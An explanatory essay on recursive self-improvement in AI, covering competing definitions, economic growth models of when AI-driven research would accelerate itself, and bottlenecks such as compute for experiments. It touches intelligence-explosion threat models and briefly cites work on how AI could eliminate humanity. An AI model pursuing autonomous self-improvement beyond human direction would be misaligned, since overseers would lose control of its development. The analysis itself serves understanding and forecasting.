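# Recursive self-improvement in AI: a possible transition and the reasons for caution

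## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do that work even better. The idea is more than sixty years old, but it remained theoretical until AI companies began giving their own models a growing share of their engineering and research. The term has no settled definition, so two people may look at the same facts and disagree about whether RSI has begun.

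*When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) describes a test that shows the mechanism on a small scale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives each new one code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Later models have found much larger speedups than earlier ones.

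Suppose Anthropic's engineers could apply these speedups to training the next Claude. The same chips would do more training, so the next model would be more capable and might find improvements that its predecessor missed. Those improvements would go into the model after that. The test does not complete this loop. People choose the goal and the measure of success, and Favaro and Clark warn against reading the results as speedups of real training.

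*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for work that improves the research process itself, so that the gain reaches whatever is making the improvements. A faster training program is a better product of research, but it does not meet this definition on its own because it leaves the research process unchanged.

### The steps in making a model

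Developers make a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, in several overlapping steps. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits one form of it, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with several recent gains in coding and mathematics. In that form, a program checks whether each answer is right, and further training makes text like the successful answers more likely. Before and during these large runs, researchers test changes to the data, the network or the training method in smaller experiments. They also measure what the model can do and how safely it behaves, and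 use the results to decide what to change next.

AI can take part in each step. In pretraining, a model can select or write its successor's training data. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call it plausible that this already happens. In reinforcement learning, a model can invent the tasks or grade the attempts. In experiments, an agent (a model running in a loop with tools such as code execution) can write the code, run the trial and analyse the outcome. In evaluation, one model can judge another's output.

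A self-improvement loop depends on its evaluator, meaning whatever decides that one version is better than another. If the evaluator is poor, the loop may run very fast without improving anything. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement and found that the evaluator was the weak point throughout. Training on self-generated material works where software can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and works less well where it cannot.

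### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes only a few lines, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), treats as the basic case for expecting machines to move far beyond human intelligence:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person in all intellectual activities.
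2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Given the definition, it is hard to deny that such a machine could design better machines. The dispute is over whether this would lead to an "explosion". The first machine might design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor might manage a further 5 per cent, and the next 2.5 per cent, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine would then design a better one, as Good supposed, but none would ever be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

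*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why real research might behave like this. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may run short of some input that better AI cannot replace. J. Storrs Hall made a related point in 2007. If people can build an AI that equals a human being, that AI can presumably build another equal, but it does not follow that either of them can improve itself without limit.

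In Chalmers's version, AI leads to "AI+" and AI+ to "AI++", but each step holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing prevents it. Massimo Pigliucci, in a critical account of a talk by Chalmers on the IEET website, objected that Chalmers would not define the three levels. The objection has some merit, because without a unit of intelligence, "better" doesn't specify the size of each step, and that size determines whether the steps add up to an explosion.

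The word "explosion" also has more than one meaning. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected an explosive development in science to follow, and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than ever before in any science. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter sense, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Such growth is called hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems frictions normally slow growth long before that point, so the curve is S-shaped. One can therefore consistently expect an explosion in Good's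 sense and rule one out in the mathematical sense.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) proposed "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He did not present it as a shortcut, because the method helps only once the system has some intelligence to apply to itself, and he expected human programmers to do most of the improving in the early stages. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. This condition rules out changes that are harmful by the program's own axioms, but also useful changes whose benefit the program cannot prove. The loop that AI companies now discuss relies on trial and measurement, which provide no such guarantee.

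### Competing definitions

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from an ordinary feature of technology to an event that has never occurred. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in human history.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, calls this broad sense "weak recursion" in a November 2026 post on Hyperdimensional. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for laying more railway, and programmers use software to write software. Ball reserves "strong recursion" for a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as he knows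 has never happened. Even humans do not qualify, since each generation passes on more knowledge but does not design better brains for its children. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. He thinks weak recursion could still bring faster gains in AI than any so far, and he does not take "weak" to mean harmless.

Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in 2002 but put the line in a different place. He called a process weakly self-improving when the improver's ability stays constant while the material it works on grows, as when human brains of roughly fixed ability built up culture. He called it strongly self-improving when the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. If people in a laboratory set the goals while each new model does more of the research than the last, Ball counts this as weak recursion because people still do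 the planning. By Yudkowsky's test it is already partly strong, because part of the improver is getting smarter. The disagreement about whether something new is under way at the AI companies is partly about which of these tests to use.

Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement narrowly, as an AI system "fully autonomously" designing and developing its own successor. They add that this has not happened and may never happen. Others use the term much more broadly. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used it for AI that helps speed up AI research, which Anthropic claimed to see early signs of. *RSI Is the New AGI* (June 2026) quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in today's systems. Readers who apply Favaro and Clark's definition to OpenAI's statement will think it claims far more than the evidence supports.

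Researchers who build self-improving programs define the term mostly by what changes and who checks it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use the revised version from then on. Roman Yampolskiy's older scheme, which *ReSI* (2026) summarises, is stricter. It distinguishes programs that modify themselves, programs that improve within a fixed algorithm, and true recursive self-improvement, where each version is better than the last at improving later versions. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed, external standard, from open-ended RSI, where it also changes the standard or the way it improves, leaving no external anchor. Nearly all of the work they surveyed is bounded, with people auditing the results, but they caution that outsiders know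 about practice inside frontier laboratories only through what the laboratories publish.

Under all of these definitions, counting "self-improving" systems is meaningless without specifying how much of the work people still do, and at which step.

### Where the self ends

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The actual process involves much more than a single program rewriting its own code to make a better version, which is the picture the phrase suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure that can improve recursively without any one AI rewriting itself. In Anthropic's case, the "self" would be something like a company: its models, staff, chips and data, along with the tests it uses to decide what to keep.

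A shortage of chips or human reviewers is an outside obstacle if the "self" is a single model, but a limit within the process if the "self" is the whole laboratory, which can overcome the shortage only by paying for more chips or reviewers. Defining the "self" as the laboratory also makes recursion look less novel, since companies have always used their products and profits to improve their products.

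Salvaggio's own worry is that the loop takes in too little from outside. He compares it to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies the last until only noise is left. He argues that many agents working on one problem tend to converge on the same ideas because they are copies of the same trained model. The comparison fits a closed system better than it fits current practice. Timing a piece of code provides information that agreement among copies could not, and people at the laboratories still bring in new problems. The comparison is stronger where no such measurement exists, for instance in deciding which problem deserves a year of work.

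### Three kinds of phase change

People who expect a transition, or "phase change", in AI think progress will shift from depending mainly on people and hardware to depending mainly on AI systems. "Phase change" can refer to any of three events: AI research continues without people, advances in AI begin to lead to further advances, or the scarce input in AI research changes. Each can happen without the other two.

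**Research without people.** Replacing all human researchers with AI does not necessarily speed up research. Suppose a laboratory's experiments already have to wait for chips, and it replaces all its researchers with AI systems of equal skill and cost. The experiments still wait as long as before, and progress continues at the old pace. Regulation or slow adoption may also keep people in jobs that a machine could fill, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that AI does.

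Cunningham and colleagues describe acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. This can happen while people still direct all the research. For example, a hundred researchers could choose every direction themselves and work with a fixed stock of chips. If each new model makes an hour of their time more productive, by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems, progress speeds up even though their time is as scarce as before.

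Automating one task can leave another as the limit on progress. Time to write code had been scarce at Anthropic, but as Claude took over most of the coding, code arrived faster than people could review it. Favaro and Clark report that human review became a new bottleneck. People remained essential, and the change did not guarantee that progress would keep accelerating.

In the most advanced of Favaro and Clark's scenarios, two of these events happen together: AI systems build their successors, and the pace of progress then depends on the supply of computing power or on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods. Whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips depends on how much each gain in capability adds to the next.

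To track AI progress over years, researchers need more than a single benchmark, or standard test, because models soon score close to the maximum and their scores no longer show which is more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, so that older and newer models can be compared on the same scale. The time horizon, from the non-profit evaluator METR, measures capability by the length of tasks a model can complete. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes. METR also reports horizons at 80 per cent success, which are shorter because the model has to be more reliable.

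Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, use both measures as examples and say that both have flaws. Salvaggio points out that benchmarks can only include problems that fit on a test, usually ones with answers a program can check. A rise in either score is therefore better evidence of skill at well-specified tasks than of skill at choosing which tasks to take on.

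## When the feedback loop would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each improvement must add to the next for acceleration to sustain itself. They start from a standard economic model of research without AI, add AI step by step, and derive a number that must exceed one. They estimate that this number is currently below one, but the estimate is based on little data, and some plausible changes to the assumptions raise it above one.

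### Research without AI

The starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which researchers produce new ideas at a rate that depends partly on the ideas they already have. For AI, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of capability. One simple measure is the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

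Jones's equation for the rate of improvement is:

new improvements per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each one's productivity. The exponent λ is at most one because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones.

Suppose β is 0.5. The exponent on A is then also 0.5, so a 1 per cent rise in A raises the yearly flow of improvements by about 0.5 per cent. Economists call this response an elasticity. If A doubles, the flow rises by about 41 per cent. But the growth rate of A is the flow divided by A, so it falls by 29 per cent. The laboratory can restore the old growth rate only by adding researchers.

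Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this elasticity has been well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find it below one when they leave out other feedback loops. Steady progress in these fields has therefore required more and more research effort.

### Adding AI to the research

Jones's equation leaves out the fact that laboratories use better algorithms to train more capable models, which then help with the research. The next version of the equation adds capability, C, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, as an input to research alongside human labour.

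Efficiency gains now affect later improvements by two routes. Suppose again that efficiency rises by 1 per cent while staff and chips stay the same. The direct route, through the stock of ideas, raises the flow of improvements by 0.5 per cent, as before. The second route is through the models. Say that more efficient training makes the next model 2 per cent more capable on some scale, and that each per cent of capability raises the flow by 0.2 per cent. This route adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent, so the total elasticity is 0.9.

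The growth rate of A is the flow of improvements divided by A. If A rises by 1 per cent and the flow rises by more than 1 per cent, the growth rate goes up. Acceleration therefore sustains itself when:

direct effect of efficiency on new improvements + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

In the example, the total is still below one. If each 1 per cent gain in capability raised the flow by 0.3 per cent instead of 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up without new staff or chips.

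### Below one, at one and above one

The growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to A raised to the power of the total elasticity minus one. With an elasticity of 0.8, a tenfold gain in efficiency reduces the growth rate to 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, times its old value. The table shows this calculation for three elasticities, with no growth in inputs and with efficiency initially tripling every year, the pace that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent progress.

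| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Yearly pace after a tenfold gain | Time for the first tenfold gain, then the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times the old rate | doubling | 2.7 years, then 4.2 years |
| 1 | unchanged | tripling | 2.1 years, then 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the old rate | 5.7-fold | 1.7 years, then 1.1 years |

The phase change can be defined precisely as the point where this number rises above one. Below one, progress on fixed inputs gradually fades unless people add more from outside. Above one, it speeds up without added inputs. An epidemic has the same kind of threshold. If each case leads to slightly fewer than one new case, the outbreak dies out unless infections keep arriving from elsewhere, and if each leads to slightly more than one, it grows by itself.

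The point at which the elasticity passes one would be hard to notice. With an elasticity of 0.99, growth is about 2 per cent slower after a tenfold gain, and with 1.01 it is about 2 per cent faster. The speed of progress does not show whether the elasticity is above or below one, because efficiency can triple every year with an elasticity below one as long as laboratories keep adding researchers and chips. Finding out whether the loop sustains itself requires separating its contribution from that of the added researchers and chips.

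Progress could also become very fast without the feedback loop sustaining itself. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of AI help that makes all research ten times faster and then leaves it at that speed. Each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape.

### Why acceleration may stop short of an explosion

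If the elasticity stayed at 1.2 forever, each tenfold gain would take 63 per cent as long as the one before. Together, these gains would take about four and a half years, at which point efficiency would be infinite. This would be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, and it depends on the elasticity never falling back to one.

Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will very probably help more with some parts of model training than with others, which would produce "growth spurts" that run out. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times more efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55 per cent of the original, so overall efficiency rises by about 80 per cent. Overall efficiency can never more than double, however much the second process improves, because the first still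 needs as much compute as before.

Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, improving the code can at most double its efficiency. AI is likely to help more with changes that are easy to check, such as faster code, than with new designs for the network.

Efficiency can accelerate without much effect outside the laboratory. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the capabilities useful for improving algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. Broad capabilities, the ones that matter across the economy, might improve more slowly if they need data that better algorithms cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they expect narrow progress to include much of coding and mathematics,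 and some of it could extend to broad capabilities.

Ord has a different reason to doubt a literal explosion. In the equations above, an improvement helps with research as soon as it exists, but in a laboratory someone has to train the new model first. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and if the gains add up without limit. If the generation time has any minimum, even one second, no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity.

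Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, in which AI researchers design the chips they run on. Faster chips make the researchers faster, so if the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. But suppose that nobody can design and make a new chip in less than three months. The fourth doubling takes three months, and so does every later one. Speed then grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

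Ord infers from this that growth would probably go through three phases. It would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, settle at a much faster exponential rate once that time cannot shrink further, and level off as the systems approach some limit. Ord's default expectation is therefore growth that is faster than exponential but never heads for infinity. If monthly growth rates kept rising in the pattern of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, capability would never become infinite, even though those rates would look like the start of an explosion under the usual equations.

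This weakens any test based only on the present elasticity. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on the whole future path, so Ord treats an elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion and one below as limited evidence against it. Cunningham and colleagues claim only that their condition describes acceleration at one point in time, and they regard even a temporary acceleration as notable.

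### Estimating the strength of the loop

Nobody can observe the elasticities in the condition directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into parts closer to available data. They first combine all research inputs into a single quantity, research effort. These inputs include human researchers, the computing power that runs AI research agents, and experimental compute, which is the computing power for trying out ideas.

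The rearrangement is simple algebra. Take a direct effect of 0.5, and suppose that each per cent of research effort raises the flow of improvements by 0.5 per cent. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by x per cent through better models, the condition is 0.5 + 0.5x > 1. Subtracting the direct effect and dividing by what remains gives (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × x > 1. The fraction in brackets is the return to research, and x is itself a product of two steps, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort. The strength of the loop is therefore:

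return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if this product exceeds one.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is because the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio shows how much progress a given increase in effort produces. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year and estimate that staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled as well, which gives a return of one.

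**Capability gained per unit of efficiency.** A model's ECI score rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, since either lets a laboratory train as if it had twice the chips.

**Research effort gained per unit of capability.** There are almost no data for this part, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how large it would have to be for the product to exceed one. It would have to be larger than 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

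To see whether that is realistic, they look at a longer span. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster, and in one well-known experiment it slowed experienced developers down. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model and its tests, put their uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly four. This is well below 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way.

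### How sensitive the answer is

The estimate of a fourfold uplift is probably too high. It comes from staff judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it "very likely to be an overestimate". In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Staff uplift also overstates the gain in research effort, because research depends on chips as well as people, and the number of chips does not quadruple when engineers write code four times as fast. Both errors make the loop look stronger than it is, which supports the conclusion that it was below the threshold over this period.

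Averaging over 16 points has the opposite effect. If the early models contributed little and the later ones a lot, the latest points are worth more than 9 per cent each. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They say that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 affected research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points would be worth 19 per cent, enough to pass the threshold with the same survey result.

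The first row of the next table shows the published calibration. The other rows each change one or two assumptions and are illustrations, not estimates. Like the published calculation, they treat an uplift as a gain in research effort of the same size.

| Assumption | Research effort gained per ECI point | Strength of the loop (self-sustaining above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points | 9% | 0.56 |
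| Twofold uplift over 16 points | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift, all in the last 8 points | 19% | 1.13 |
| Twelvefold uplift over 16 points | 17% | 1.01 |
| Twelvefold uplift over 20 points | 13% | 0.81 |
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, efficiency growing tenfold a year | 9% | 1.18 |

The two twelvefold rows differ only in the number of points, but one is just above the line and the other is clearly below it. The first is closer to the line than the gap between 17 and 15 per cent implies, because the 15 per cent is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to almost 17 per cent in ordinary terms. The number of points also matters for the published fourfold uplift. That figure comes from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models have different scores, the gain per point changes.

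The last row shows how much the result depends on the return to research. The threefold growth in efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the entire process of making a model. Since the ECI scores finished models, a figure for the entire process is arguably the better match. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7 or 8 per cent per point, so the 9 per cent that seemed too low would be high enough.

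Growth in research effort is just as uncertain. Its growth rate is an average over the inputs, weighted by how much the laboratory spends on each, and laboratories do not publish those amounts. If every input triples, research effort triples whatever the weights are, so Cunningham and colleagues did not need the spending data. The weights matter if one input grows much faster than the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If running these models had become a substantial part of spending, research effort grew by much more than a factor of three, the return to research was lower, and the threshold was higher than 15 per cent.

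A surge of this kind also breaks the assumption of steady growth, on which the formula for the return depends. Suppose that a laboratory raises its research effort fivefold in a year but efficiency still only triples, because the new effort has not yet produced results. The formula gives a return of 0.68 instead of one, although ideas have become no harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by using figures from before the surge, but this means they judge the loop of 2026 by a return to research from an earlier period.

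They also describe a way to estimate the missing part without asking staff about uplift. If a laboratory divides its money sensibly, the share it spends on running AI for research shows how much that input contributes. Multiplying this share by the value of better AI relative to more AI gives the research effort gained per point. Older studies put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3. For the product to reach 0.15, running AI would have to take up about half of all research spending at the higher value, and all of it at the lower. The estimate is weak evidence because it is out of date and combines studies of different tasks. But it too suggests that the loop was below one while people and experiments accounted for most of the cost.

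### When AI does all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more dramatic result in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They asked what would happen once AI could do all of the research, while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

In that situation, better software increases the research workforce. If a model runs twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer. Ord puts this into Jones's equation by replacing research labour L with compute multiplied by A, which raises the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. The exponent exceeds one whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently, whenever the return to research, λ divided by β, exceeds one.

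Eth and Davidson judged that the feedback loop would probably sustain itself, because AI software seems to improve faster than the research effort behind it grows. They concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months. They also examined two obstacles that could prevent this, a shortage of compute for experiments and the time needed to train each generation.

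Their conclusion is compatible with the estimate of 0.56, which describes a period when people still did much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of one, which in Eth and Davidson's setting is exactly the borderline between acceleration and fading progress. If research effort triples each year, 3.5-fold annual growth in efficiency gives a return of 1.14 and fully automated research accelerates, while 2.5-fold growth gives a return of 0.83 and progress fades. Both efficiency growth rates are among the published estimates, so the existing data do not settle which would happen.

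The step from today's research to full automation is also a long extrapolation. The standard growth models assume that every doubling of the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers, because adding more helps only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A rule that holds when a field grows from a thousand people to two thousand may fail when it grows from a million AI researchers to two million. The author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

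### The slower loop through revenue and chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips, which isolates the effect of better software. In practice, AI companies earn more money from more capable models and spend it on more chips and data, which make the next models more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues regard this loop as "self-evidently" under way within individual companies.

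Acceleration then sustains itself if the strengths of several loops add up to more than one. One is the software loop described above. In another, greater capability brings in revenue, which pays for training compute and data that raise capability further. In a third, revenue pays for the compute that experiments and AI researchers use. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone may be strong enough together.

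For example, take the estimate of 0.56 for software. Suppose that 10 per cent more training compute led to better models, higher revenue and a 5 per cent faster rate of adding compute. This compute loop would have a strength of 0.5, and the two together would reach 1.06. The 0.5 is only an illustration. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the combined condition, which requires five more elasticities.

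The evidence is mixed. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and faster at some, including Anthropic. But most of the money they spend comes from outside investors rather than revenue, so the loop depends on investors' expectations and could weaken if they lost confidence, even while the models improved. AI's effect on the economy as a whole has been small. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The difference between the leading companies and the wider economy matters because a single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry can buy more only if someone makes more.

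If the "self" that improves includes the chip suppliers as well as the laboratory, new chips no longer count as outside help.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) take this wider view. They model several research sectors, in which advances in one make research in the others more productive, and add the loop through economic output. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change this as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

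The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so the six years are not a forecast from the present. Ord's point about generation times also applies here. An economy like the simulated one may grow explosively for a time, but building factories and training models take some minimum time, which would stop it short of a true singularity. The agreement between these models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson worked on both this model and the Forethought one, Halperin co-wrote both this paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues, and all three build on Jones.

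Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself after automation: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative reasons, and they draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, who also co-authored the simulation.

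The loops most likely to sustain themselves are also slow. According to Ord, an agent can revise the software around a model in seconds, and researchers can improve pretraining in months, but a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Chip factories and power supplies take years to build. A self-sustaining economic loop could therefore keep AI progress accelerating for a long time without producing the sudden jump that Eth and Davidson describe, which would occur within months and on existing chips.

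## What could hold the loop back

A feedback loop that can sustain itself today may weaken later, because better AI does not supply everything AI research needs. An input that runs short while the others grow becomes a bottleneck. How much it slows progress depends on whether a laboratory can use more of another input instead.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose ten researchers share 1,000 chips. Testing an idea takes 100 chips for a week, so the group tests ten ideas a week, and one works. Now 990 AI researchers of equal skill join, but the group gets no new chips for experiments. It has a hundred times as many ideas and can still test only ten a week. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a full test, progress stays at one improvement a week. Researchers and chips are then complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

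The result is different if the larger group of researchers can substitute thinking for some of its chip use. It might examine each idea at length and test only those with a 50% chance of success, which would give five improvements a week from the same ten tests. It might also find a way to run each test on ten chips instead of 100.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers can substitute for chips. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. Below one, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are, while above one there is no such cap. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that below one, software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. They consider this implausible, since a fixed number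 of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices, since a laboratory that can easily replace staff with chips will shift strongly towards chips when they become cheaper relative to staff. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. An elasticity of 2.6 would mean that chips are no serious bottleneck.

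They then repeated the estimate, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which become more expensive as those models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that chips are an almost complete bottleneck. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment.

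The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption implies that a laboratory can run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu accept that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The more optimistic estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.5 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, under another way of calculating chip prices.

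Better researchers probably do waste fewer experiments, as the usual reply to the compute argument holds, but choosing better ideas can help only so much. In the example, the group can get at most ten improvements from ten tests. To go further, it needs more valuable ideas or smaller tests whose results still hold for large models. If a test at one thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility and find that it does not remove the bottleneck if the tests stay at a fixed fraction of full size. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

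Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and that more research could improve the methods. The paper also accepts that small runs may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, points out that how far thinking can replace testing depends on the ideas themselves. Intelligence can't replace testing at all if the value of each idea is an independent random draw, but if the ideas have some underlying structure, an intelligent system can learn from one test about many untested ideas.

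Laboratories could settle much of this by randomly varying how much staff and compute each research team gets, then comparing the teams' progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose such an experiment but admit it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Compute for training

Some good ideas are of little use without a very large training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions explained an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All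 the changes together, including a switch to a newer type of network, made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale. This is less than the 21.7 times found by multiplying the separate gains, because the effects of some improvements overlap.

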